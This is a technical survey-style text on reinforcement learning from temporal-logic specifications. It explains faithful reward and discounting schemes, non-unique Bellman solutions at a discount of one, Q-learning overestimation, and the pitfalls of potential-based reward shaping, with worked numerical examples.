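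The first keeps the random ending but gives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, so the probability that the run ends is 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions. Every policy's expected reward therefore grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − ζ), and the ranking of policies stays the same. Adding the random ending to the counting reward, which is unfaithful on its own, makes it faithful for a large enough ζ.

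The second removes the random ending. It gives a reward of 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the next, ζ² for the one after that, and so on. A run would have survived i random draws with probability ζⁱ, so giving a reward of ζⁱ produces the same expected reward without any draw.

| Reward | At an accepting transition | Expected reward of a run with n accepting transitions | With infinitely many |
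|---|---|---|---|
| Single payment | Run ends with probability 1 − ζ and pays 1 | 1 − ζⁿ | 1 |
| Payment every time | Pays 1, then run ends with probability 1 − ζ | (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ) | 1/(1 − ζ) |
| Discount on payment | Pays 1, then all later rewards shrink by ζ | (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ) | 1/(1 − ζ) |

Hahn and colleagues summarise the last version as "discount whenever you have earned a reward". Unlike in ordinary discounting, a step without an accepting transition does not discount later rewards, so a policy gains nothing by reaching accepting transitions quickly. This version's returns also vary the least. At ζ = 0.99, a run with infinitely many accepting transitions always earns 100. If the run instead receives a reward at every accepting transition and ends at random, it still earns 100 on average, but with a standard deviation of almost 100.

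### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues had reached a similar reward in 2019 by another route. They pay 1 − γ_B at each accepting state and discount by γ_B there. At all other states they pay nothing and discount by γ, which is closer to 1. As γ approaches 1, γ_B must approach it too, but more slowly:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}=0$$

They prove that a policy's value then approaches its satisfaction probability, and that, beyond some threshold below 1, the policy with the highest value also has the highest satisfaction probability.

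The limit condition keeps the waiting time between accepting states from mattering. If a run visits an accepting state every n steps forever, its value just before collecting a reward is

$$\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\,\gamma^{\,n-1}}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{1+(n-1)\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}}$$

The value is near 1 only if the ratio in the denominator is small compared with 1/n. If both discount factors are equal, as with the constant discount factor that favours the gamble, the ratio is 1 and the value is roughly 1/n, the frequency of accepting states.

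A later example by Bozkurt and colleagues, from their work on differentiable simulation, shows why both discount factors must be chosen carefully. One policy visits an accepting state at each of the first 1,000 steps and never again, which violates the specification. Another visits one every 1,000 steps forever, which satisfies it. The table gives each policy's value under different discount factors, starting with those Bozkurt and colleagues used in their 2019 experiments.

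| γ_B | γ | 1,000 visits, then none | One visit every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.99996 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0.095 | 0.010 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999999 | 0.095 | 0.50 |

Raising γ_B alone lowers the value of both policies, the second more than the first. The right policy has the higher value only when γ also moves much closer to 1. The 2019 settings suited the 2019 tasks, which were small grids where accepting states recur quickly. In one of them, a robot that sometimes slips sideways had to settle in a safe cell. The shortest route entered a forbidden cell with probability 0.2. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a route without this risk.

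The later work's practical advice is to start with a smaller discount factor, because it makes learning more stable, and raise it until training becomes unstable. If the designer expects the required behaviour to show within H steps, the discount over H steps should stay above about 0.05. This procedure finds the largest discount factor at which training stays stable, which may still be below the threshold for faithfulness.

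The 2020 paper connects the two approaches. If a learner with an ordinary discount factor γ uses the reward that is multiplied by ζ each time the learner receives it, later rewards are multiplied by γ after an ordinary step and by ζγ after an accepting one. Bozkurt and colleagues use the same two discount factors, with γ_B = ζγ. In this reading, ζ makes the reward faithful, and γ only makes Q-learning converge. Setting γ to 1 would simplify the theory, but Q-learning can then settle on wrong values.

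### Four rewards compared

Hahn and colleagues compared these rewards on eleven small problems, in the same experiment that showed how little can be learned about satisfaction from the Q-table. They tested the single reward, the reward given every time, the discount applied when a reward is given, and the plain count of accepting transitions. They varied ζ, the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the length of training, and kept the discount factor γ at 0.99999. The experiment comprised 207,900 runs and took more than 100 days of computing time.

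On most problems, learning took about as long with the single reward as with the discount on reward. The largest difference was for a robot in a randomly changing wind, where the fastest reliable settings took 52 seconds with the single reward and 4 seconds with the discount. Learning with the plain count was slower than with either on all eleven problems.

Giving a reward every time and ending the run at random did badly, although this scheme is as faithful as the other two. Q-learning estimates the value of a state from the action that looks best, so an action that happened to be lucky raises the estimate. Because returns vary so much under this reward, Q-learning overestimated values by a factor of up to about 3.5. With γ so close to 1, discounting corrects such errors only slowly.

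The fastest setting that looked good in the Q-table failed the model checker's test on six of the eleven problems with the single reward, seven with the reward given every time, two with the discount applied at each reward, and none with the plain count.

On the gamble, the learner found the safe policy only because it had not converged, so that last result does not support counting. At γ = 0.99999, the risky policy has a value of 90,000 and the safe one 50,000, and it takes very long training for a table that starts near zero to reach such values.

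### Rewards that grow with each visit

More recent work still discounts when it gives a reward, but lets the size of the reward vary. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* extends a method that Shao and Kwiatkowska first published in 2023. A counter in the product records how many accepting states the run has visited, up to a maximum K. A visit at count n earns a reward of Rₙ, and all later rewards are multiplied by 1 − Rₙ. Other steps use a discount factor γ close to 1. If the reward is the same at every count, this is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues.

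If γ is close enough to 1 to ignore, a run with payments r₁, r₂, … has the return

$$1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)(1-r_3)\cdots$$

This is the probability that a run ends if the first accepting visit ends it with probability r₁, the second with probability r₂, and so on. The counter therefore amounts to a ζ that changes during the run. In the experiments, K was 5 or 10 and the reward per visit rose evenly from 0 to 0.1, so early visits added little. With K = 10, a run that makes ten accepting visits and then fails receives 0.37, compared with 0.65 if the reward is 0.1 at every visit. After 20 visits the advantage is smaller, 0.78 compared with 0.88, because the later visits all receive the full 0.1.

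The thesis proves that suitable values exist for the largest reward U and the discount factor γ, and goes further than earlier work by explaining how to choose them. It recommends U = 1/C, where C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run enters a region where it can only fail. This is not always enough. For the policy with 20 accepting transitions before failure, the rule gives U = 0.05. If every visit gives that reward, the policy earns 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64 and still beats the rival that succeeds half the time. The rule does not account for the gap between the best policies, which the original condition for ζ includes.

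For designers who do not know C, the thesis suggests an upper bound, the number of states divided by the smallest non-zero transition probability. This bound can be far too low. For example, a robot might make an accepting visit at every toss of a fair coin and fail permanently after ten heads in a row. The environment needs 11 states, so the bound is 22, but ten heads in a row take 2,046 tosses on average.

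The experimental results are more encouraging. The experiments used three grid environments with random movement and 100 training runs for each method, and a model checker computed the exact satisfaction probabilities. Learning was faster with the counter than with the schemes of Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues. It sped up even more with a second addition, which uses the designer's knowledge of the automaton to update the table for every automaton state after each real step, as if the robot had taken the same step with different histories. On a frozen lake where the robot often slides sideways, learners with this addition found the best policy after about 150,000 steps, while the older methods had barely begun to improve after 1.2 million.

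In a sensitivity test on one of the grids, raising U from 0.1 to 0.5 or lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 led to the wrong policy, while lowering U to 0.01 or raising γ to 0.995 did not. An engineer can run such a test only with a model checker and a known environment.

Chang and Bansal avoid the parameter ζ, but for a simpler kind of task. Their algorithm uses Q-learning without a discount factor to learn the probability of reaching a target. It fixes the value of target states at 1 and of all other terminal states at 0, and these values spread backwards through the table. Their convergence proof uses the expected time until the run ends in place of a discount factor, so it doesn't cover a robot that can stay among non-terminal states forever, such as one that has to keep returning to a station. To use the algorithm for such a task, a designer must first turn endless repetition into reaching a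 target. Ending the run at random does this, but the designer must then choose ζ again.

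## Setting a discount factor to one

The scheme with two discount factors uses γ_B at accepting states and γ, which is closer to one, everywhere else. Setting γ = 1 leaves one parameter fewer to choose, and a run that keeps returning to accepting states then earns exactly 1, however long it takes between visits. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) call this "eventual discounting" in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* and bound the resulting loss in satisfaction probability. If failing runs make at most O accepting visits on average, whatever the policy, then the policy with the highest return has a satisfaction probability within 2 log(1/γ_B) · O of the best possible. For O = 20 and γ_B = 0.999, this bound is about 0.04.

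The theorem concerns the policy with the highest return, which a learner still has to find. Q-learning cannot always find it, although Voloshin and colleagues write that any Q-learning or policy-gradient method can.

### The equation that a learner solves

A return is a sum over a whole run, but Q-learning never computes that sum. It looks for a table of values that agree with each other from one step to the next. For a fixed policy, this agreement is the Bellman equation:

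$$V(s)=R(s)+\Gamma(s)\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,V(s')$$

R(s) is the reward in state s, Γ(s) is the discount factor there, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. The true returns always satisfy this equation, but other tables of values may satisfy it too.

Discounting rules out all but one solution to the value equation. Suppose a robot stays at a station forever, earns 1 per step and discounts by 0.9. The station's value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9V, whose only solution is 10. A learner that starts from 0 and repeatedly applies the right-hand side gets 1, 1.9, 2.71, rising towards 10. If it starts from 100, it gets 91, 82.9, 75.6, falling towards 10. Each update shrinks the gap between the two sequences by a tenth. An update that shrinks every gap by at least a fixed factor is called a contraction. It allows only one solution, because updating a solution leaves it unchanged,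 so the gap between two different solutions would have to both shrink and stay the same.

With many states, the largest gap in the table shrinks to at most its previous size times the largest discount factor. The factors may differ between states, as *AdaGamma* (2026) proves for a version of the equation with an entropy bonus, but they must all stay below some bound less than one.

### A dead end worth more than success

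Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, show what can happen at γ = 1 with an environment of three states. From the start, one action leads to a goal, which is an accepting state, and the other leads to a dead end, which is not. The robot stays forever in whichever it reaches. The equations for the two are

$$V(\text{goal})=1-\gamma_B+\gamma_B V(\text{goal}),\qquad V(\text{dead end})=V(\text{dead end})$$

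The first equation has the single solution 1, while the second holds for any number. The true return of the dead end is 0, but a table that gives it the value 2 also solves the equations, and a learner using that table prefers the dead end to the goal.

A learner can end up with such a table because of its initial values. Programmers sometimes fill a Q-table with high values so that untried actions look attractive. If every entry starts at 2, the goal's value falls towards 1, but the dead end's values stay at 2 because each update there takes a weighted average of 2 and 2.

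With γ slightly below one, the dead end's value falls, but slowly. At γ = 0.99999 and a learning rate of 1, it takes about 69,000 updates to fall from 2 to 1. With a learning rate of 1/n, which meets the conditions of Watkins and Dayan, the same drop takes more than 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ updates.

### When the solution is unique

Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy at γ = 1, the true returns are the only solution if the value is zero throughout every final set without accepting states. A run that enters such a set stays there forever and earns nothing. In a final set with accepting states, the discount γ_B applies repeatedly, which restores the contraction and forces all values to 1. Runs eventually leave all other states, so the values in the final sets determine the values there. If every final set contains an accepting state, γ = 1 causes no problem.

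When the automaton registers a failure, a training program can easily impose the condition. Once the warehouse robot enters the forklift lane, the automaton is in "failed", and the program can fix the value at zero. But if the robot is stuck behind a closed door, the automaton is still in "clear". Recognising this dead end requires information about which transitions are possible, which a model-free learner doesn't have.

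Xuan and colleagues list four published methods that allow γ = 1: eventual discounting, the visit counter from Shao and Kwiatkowska's *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023), a 2021 motion-planning method by Cai and colleagues, and the certified learning of Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate. Shao and Kwiatkowska allow any discount factor above zero and up to one. For convergence they cite Watkins and Dayan, whose main proof requires a factor below one.

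This does not show that any published experiment went wrong. The policies that Voloshin and colleagues trained visibly accomplished their tasks, although nobody could compute satisfaction probabilities for the continuous cases. For continuous actions, they also used a policy-gradient method that sums the rewards a run actually collected, and in a dead end that sum is zero regardless of what a table of values contains.

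### Starting from zero

One remedy is to start every value at zero. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that this works for exact updates under a fixed policy. Values in dead ends stay at zero because each update there only averages zeros. In other states, a single update may not shrink the largest error, but enough updates together do.

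In their example, state C leads to B, B leads to A, and A leads back to B. Only A is accepting, and γ_B is 0.99. All true values are 1, so if the estimates start at zero, every initial error is 1. The first update lowers the error at A to 0.99, the second passes this improvement on to B, and the third passes it on to C. The largest error therefore stays at 1 for two updates and falls to 0.99 at the third.

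In general, the largest error after k updates is at most

$$\bigl(1-(1-\gamma_B)\,\varepsilon^{n}\bigr)^{\lfloor k/(n+1)\rfloor}$$

times the largest true value. Here n is the number of non-accepting states outside dead ends, and ε is the smallest non-zero transition probability. This worst-case bound can be extremely weak. With n = 10, ε = 0.1 and γ_B = 0.99, it guarantees an improvement of one part in 10¹² for every 11 updates.

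The proof requires known transition probabilities and a fixed policy. Xuan and Wang leave open whether the result holds for Q-learning, because a learner changes its policy during training, and a new policy can create new dead ends.

### A value that can only rise

A 2020 example from Hahn and colleagues shows that a zero start is not enough for Q-learning. It uses the single reward with random ending, with ζ = 1/2 and γ = 1. In one state, the robot can either try or wait. Each try is an accepting transition, so half the time it ends the run with a reward of 1. Otherwise, the robot is equally likely to return to the same state or break down for good. The value x of trying satisfies x = 1/2 + x/4, so x = 2/3.

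Waiting leaves the robot where it is and earns nothing, so its entry follows the rule

$$Q(\text{wait})\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(\text{wait})+\alpha\max\bigl(Q(\text{try}),Q(\text{wait})\bigr)$$

The maximum is never below Q(wait), so Q(wait) can never fall. With a learning rate of 1/2, three rewards of 1 in a row raise Q(try) from 0 to 0.875. If the robot then waits five times, Q(wait) rises to about 0.85. Later breakdowns lower Q(try) again but leave Q(wait) unchanged.

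A decreasing learning rate does not help. At a rate of 1/n, the first update of an entry overwrites it completely, so one successful try followed by one wait sets both entries to 1. Q(try) then settles at 0.75 while Q(wait) stays at 1, so the learned policy always waits and earns nothing. These values still solve the Bellman equation for the best policy, since Q(wait) equals the larger of the two values and Q(try) = 1/2 + 1/4 · 1 = 0.75.

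Exact updates that start from zero cannot lead to this mistake. They preserve the order between tables, so a table that starts below the true values stays below them. With sampled updates, one lucky outcome can raise an entry above its true value.

The error does no harm in this example, because a robot that keeps trying eventually breaks down, and every policy has a satisfaction probability of zero. The error matters if the robot can also take a route that leads with probability 0.8 to a place where accepting transitions continue forever, and otherwise to a breakdown. The reward correctly ranks this route above trying, with values of 0.8 and 2/3, but a learner whose entry for waiting is stuck at 0.85 still chooses the state where it can wait.

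If the robot instead receives a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, the true value of trying is 4/3. Each lucky return raises Q(try), waiting preserves the increase, and the next lucky return raises it further. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the values almost surely grow without limit. The overestimates they measured at γ = 0.99999 are a milder form of the same problem.

### Values that share weights

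With a neural network, starting all values at zero can fail even without lucky samples, because training on one state also changes the values of others. In the three-state example, an approximator with a single weight w might give the goal the value w and the dead end the value 1.2w. If w starts at zero, updates at the goal push it towards 1, which raises the dead end's value towards 1.2, and the learner prefers the dead end. Updates in the dead end never correct this, because their target always equals the current estimate. A larger network could represent the correct values, 1 for the goal and 0 for the dead end, but at γ = 1 the dead end's updates would still not move the network towards them.

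Some theory of function approximation excludes dead ends at γ = 1 by assumption. *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) allows the discount factor to vary between states but requires the product of the factors along a run to approach zero with probability one. A dead end at γ = 1 violates this requirement because the product stops shrinking once a run enters it.

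In continuous environments, the Bellman equation may have more than one solution even with discounting. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) studies linear systems with quadratic costs. With ten state variables, the equation has at least 184,756 solutions, and only one keeps the system stable. Value-based learners can converge to one of the others. The contraction argument fails here because the gap between two solutions can be infinite. For example, if a system doubles its state x at every step at no cost, and the discount factor is 1/2, the equation is V(x) = ½V(2x), and V(x) = cx solves it for every c.

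Returns that represent satisfaction probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Restricting the network's output to this range rules out such solutions when γ is below one. At γ = 1, a dead end could still have any value between 0 and 1.

### Finding out which part is wrong

The same bad controller can result from an unfaithful reward or from a faithful reward that the learner evaluates wrongly, but the two problems need different repairs. In the one-time gamble, the risky policy earns more than the safe one, so the designer has to change the reward. In the waiting example, the reward ranks the options correctly but the table is wrong, so the algorithm or its settings have to change.

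Without a model, an engineer can often detect a wrong table by freezing the policy, running it many times and comparing the average return with the table's value for the starting state. A converged learner in the gamble passes this test, but the robot that waits forever fails it, because it collects nothing while its table shows 0.85. The runs must be long enough to contain most of the return, and even then, passing does not show that the reward is faithful.

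Hahn and colleagues repair the algorithm by learning with γ below one. The learning rate has to go to zero at a fixed γ before γ goes to one, and the reverse order fails. If undiscounted returns are finite, a policy that is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold is also optimal without discounting. They cite a general bound for this threshold. For four states and transition probabilities with numerators and denominators up to 10, the bound is within 10⁻³⁸ of one, which standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly one. A much lower γ is often enough, but the designer does not know how much lower it can be.

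Chang and Bansal remove the loops instead. Before learning, they find each set of non-terminal states in which the robot could stay forever and merge it into a single state. In the waiting example, this deletes "wait" and leaves Q = 1/2 + Q/4, whose only solution is 2/3. Each exact update now multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/T, where T is the longest expected time to the end of a run. Here T is 4/3, so each update removes three quarters of the error.

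Merging requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Chang and Bansal needed it for three of their nine benchmark problems. Merging also protects the policy. Without it, "wait" and "try" would both have a correct value of 2/3, and a controller that picks the action with the higher value could break the tie by waiting forever.

Even with a unique solution, learning can be impractically slow. On a benchmark whose goal is 76 steps from the start, the basic version of the algorithm still had an error of 1.0 after 280 million samples, although every episode reached the goal. When Chang and Bansal applied each episode's updates from the goal back to the start, 215 samples were enough.

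Model-based methods can at least make the ambiguity visible. Palasamudram and colleagues estimate transition probabilities and keep a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable value. If the bounds never meet, an engineer knows that the value is still uncertain. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) describes a two-state loop in which the upper bound stays at 1 while the true value is 0.5.

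### Discounting in recent practice

Deep reinforcement learning usually keeps the discount factor below one for stability. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as common experience, even for tasks whose objective has no discount. However, when a neural Q-learner tuned a search algorithm in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), discount factors of 0.9998 and 1 were among the most robust settings with one reward function. With another, larger factors tended to do worse.

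Eventual discounting can also leave a learner without guidance. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) points out that if irreversible failure is impossible, almost any policy that keeps exploring eventually satisfies the specification, so all automaton states have the same value. Its method therefore adds an imaginary failed state that the automaton can enter from anywhere, which has the same effect as a discount at every step.

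An appendix to *DeepLTL* (2024) presents eventual discounting as a way to find the policy with the highest satisfaction probability, and extends Voloshin and colleagues' bound from one specification to a distribution of specifications. The training method in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* instead uses a constant discount factor, which gave a better training signal in practice, as it had in earlier work. It also adds a reward of −1 when the automaton enters a failed state. A constant factor restores the contraction but brings back the problem of counting accepting transitions. In the one-time gamble with a discount factor of 0.99, a single penalty of 1 is far too small to make the safe policy better.

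## Adding hints: potential-based reward shaping

A reward that tracks a specification often gives the learner no feedback until its first accepting transition. Designers therefore add hints, which are small extra rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping. In its best-known failure, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a learner to balance on a bicycle and ride to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

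Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a short chain of states with the goal at one end. The last step earns a reward of 100, and every other step earns −1. If the designer adds 3 for each earlier step toward the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back still earns −1. An agent that goes back and forth gains 1 every two steps, so without discounting, it earns more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal.

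Modern algorithms fail in the same way. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained neural-network controllers on a nine-by-nine grid where the start and goal were separated by a wall or a strip of lava with a single gap. When they gave a bonus for every reduction in distance and no penalty for moving away, none of 20 training runs learned the task. A back-and-forth loop of six actions earns up to 0.118. Repeated forever with a discount factor of 0.99, the loop earns up to 2.0 in total, while reaching the goal earns less than 1.

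### Why potentials cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of hint that is always safe. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to every step from s to s′ the reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a run of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

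The potential of every state along the way appears in the sum twice, added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and the two terms cancel because they have the same weight. If potentials are bounded and γ is below one, the first term on the right goes to zero as N grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same constant. The same holds from any later state, so the value of each action a in state s becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and the order of the actions stays the same.

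In Klassen's chain, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 keep the reward for a step forward at 2 but make the reward for a step back −4. Going back and forth then loses 2 every two steps, as it did without shaping. The theorem fixes only the discounted total, so single steps in a loop can still earn a positive extra reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

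Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from potential-based shaping and rescaling all rewards by a positive factor, any change to the reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) later strengthened this result. Failure penalties are not potential-based, but they are meant to change the best policy.

### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state. With it, the best actions have a value of zero and all other actions have negative values, so the learner can identify a best action from the expected reward of a single step. Designers don't know this potential before learning, so they use estimates such as the distance to a goal. Wiewiora proved in 2003, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar recount, that shaping is equivalent to starting the learner's values at Φ instead of zero, so a poor potential has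 the same effect as poor initial values.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two estimates, the straight-line distance to the goal and the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The agent saw only the seven-by-seven or five-by-five area in front of it. The table shows the success rate on the lava task, averaged over training, with ten runs in each cell.

| Extra reward | 7×7 view | 5×5 view |
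|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The straight line often points into the lava, while the shortest path leads through the gap. But computing shortest paths requires a map, which a model-free learner may not have.

Even the better potential sometimes prevented learning. On the task with an ordinary wall and the smaller view, the agent went in loops and never learned in three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential, while all ten runs without shaping succeeded. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. They added a constant to the potential, which turned that reward into a penalty, but two of ten runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

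### An unfaithful reward stays unfaithful

The theorem relates the shaped reward to the designer's original reward, not to a specification. If the original reward favours the wrong policy, the shaped reward favours it by the same margin. In the warehouse with the obvious reward machine and a discount factor of 0.9, the short way past the forklift lane earns 5.0 from the hall and the long way earns 3.3. If the designer gives the hall a potential of 2, these returns fall to 3.0 and 1.3. The short way still leads by 1.7, and a good potential only helps the learner find it sooner.

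For the same reason, a potential cannot replace a failure penalty. Suppose the designer gives the automaton state "failed" a potential of −1,000 and "clear" a potential of 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, entering the lane then gives a shaping reward of −900. But every later step in "failed" gives 0.9 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 100, and these rewards have a discounted total of exactly 900, which cancels the penalty. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a milder version, lowering the straight-line potential in cells next to the lava. It made no measurable difference to learning, and early in training the agent died in 56% of episodes, compared with 53% without it.

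If the original reward is faithful, the theorem lets the designer add hints without a new proof about the specification, as long as the theorem's conditions hold in the actual program.

### Episodes that stop early

Training usually consists of short episodes, and the term γᴺΦ(s_N) has not vanished when an episode stops. Suppose that each episode lasts ten steps, the discount factor is 0.99, and the robot can park at a spot with a potential of 5. The start and the goal have a potential of 0, and reaching the goal earns 1. A robot that parks ends the episode with

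$$0.99^{10}\times 5\approx 4.5$$

of unearned reward. A robot that reaches the goal on the tenth step gets 0.91. In an endless run, the parked robot would lose 0.05 at every step until nothing was left of its gain, but the episode ends long before that. It would have to last 170 steps before finishing became the better choice.

Grześ's *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards for entering them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner chooses the state with no task reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Omitting the shaping reward on the final step is not enough, because the states just before the terminal ones may have the same difference in potential.

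Grześ's solution is to count the potential of an episode's last state as zero, though the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The final step then cancels everything the robot has gained from rising potentials. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes a drawback when the task reward is zero everywhere except at the goal: all episodes from the same start that miss the goal have the same return, whether they came close or not. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end and gives up the guarantee.

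If the episode ended only because of a time limit, a program can also avoid the problem by treating the last state as an ordinary one. Q-learning then adds the estimated value of that state to its final update, as if the run continued. The shaped estimate settles at the unshaped value minus Φ(s_N), so the unearned reward cancels. A third option is to shrink the extra rewards to zero during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one such algorithm, which its inventors developed after finding that an earlier potential-based method could change the best policy.

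Setting final potentials to zero can also make early training more dangerous, which matters if the training takes place on a real robot. In the lava experiments, potentials were negative and rose towards zero at the goal, so any step that ended the episode earned a positive extra reward. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earned 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The extra rewards add up to the same total over any whole episode, so dying is never the best policy, but the agent has not learned this early in training. During the first 500,000 training steps with the larger view, the agent died in 22.5% of episodes without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential.

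### When the discount factors do not match

The cancellation also requires the shaping term to use the learner's own discount factor, which is easy to get wrong when the discounting is stronger at accepting transitions. In the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, the discount factor Γ(s) is γ_B at accepting states and γ elsewhere, so the matching shaping term is Γ(s)Φ(s′) − Φ(s). It cancels because w_tΓ(s_t) = w_{t+1}, where w_t is the weight of the reward at step t, equal to the product of the discount factors for the first t steps.

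Suppose that the program instead uses γ in the shaping term everywhere, as in the textbook formula. Step t then contributes

$$w_t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\bigl[w_{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-w_t\Phi(s_t)\bigr]+w_t\bigl(\gamma-\Gamma(s_t)\bigr)\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The part in square brackets cancels along the run. The last part is zero at ordinary states, but each accepting state leaves a surplus of

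$$w_t\,(\gamma-\gamma_B)\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

With γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, this is 0.00999 times the potential of the next state, before weighting. The true reward at an accepting state is 1 − γ_B = 0.01, so a next-state potential of 1 nearly doubles the reward.

If every accepting state leads to the same positive potential, the surplus only rescales the reward. Otherwise, it can reverse the ranking of policies. For example, apart from the usual constant, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 and moves to a potential of 1 whenever it succeeds earns about 1.8, while one that always succeeds but moves to a potential of 0 earns about 1.

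Negative potentials are worse. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps to the next accepting state, and this number is 2 just after each visit. A run that satisfies the specification then earns about 1 in true rewards and −2 in surpluses, for a total of about −1. A run that never reaches an accepting state earns 0, so the learner prefers it.

Which state's discount factor belongs in the shaping term depends on how the program discounts rewards. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* uses the factor of the state that the automaton enters. This is correct if the program weights each step's reward by the discount accumulated on arrival, but not if it uses the discount accumulated before the step.

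That method also sets γ to one away from accepting states, so discounting may never shrink a potential's contribution to the return. The paper's theorem therefore covers only policies whose accumulated discount goes to zero, which are those that keep visiting accepting states forever. Suppose a robot gets stuck behind a closed door while the automaton is in a state with a potential of 0.8. The robot keeps this 0.8 forever, while a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 0.7, and otherwise ends in a failed state with potential zero, earns only 0.7. This is another form of the problem in which a dead end keeps its initial value at γ = 1.

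### Potentials on automaton states

An automaton can supply the potential without a map of the environment, because its states record how much of the task is done. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat a reward machine as a small environment in which the learner can choose any transition. They calculate the best discounted return from each machine state and use its negative as the potential. For the task of bringing coffee to an office without breaking decorations, with γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the robot has the coffee, −1 once it has the coffee, and 0 after the task ends.

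| Step | Task reward | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary step without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
| Picking up the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Any ordinary step with coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| Delivering the coffee | 1 | 1 |
| Breaking a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| Breaking a decoration with coffee | 0 | 1 |

The discounted extra rewards add up to 0.9 in every run, whether the robot wanders forever or immediately breaks a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that they cannot give the bad ending a lower potential than the good one, because the theorem requires equal potentials at all endings.

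In the paper's experiments, shaping sped up Q-learning in two grid worlds. In an environment with moving coloured balls, which needed a neural network, shaping made every method tested perform worse when the learner had to handle several tasks. The potential depends only on the machine state, so it does not help the robot find its way to the next event.

Other methods assign higher potentials to states closer to acceptance. Parac and colleagues extend this to unreliable labels, where the learner has only probabilities for the machine's current state, by averaging the states' potentials, weighted by probability. If the robot has the coffee with probability 0.7, and the potentials with and without it are 2 and 1, the average is 1.7. *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* computes potentials from an estimate of how the automaton moves between states. The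 estimate starts from the optimistic assumption that the robot can trigger any available transition in a single step, and the learner corrects it with experience. Transitions that the robot rarely triggers come to contribute less to the potential.

Shaping does not always help. In *RECREG* (2026), which concerns safety requirements, a potential based on distance in the automaton slightly destabilised learning and led to a suboptimal policy. A second form of shaping, based on cycles in the automaton, made learning more stable and led to the best policy.

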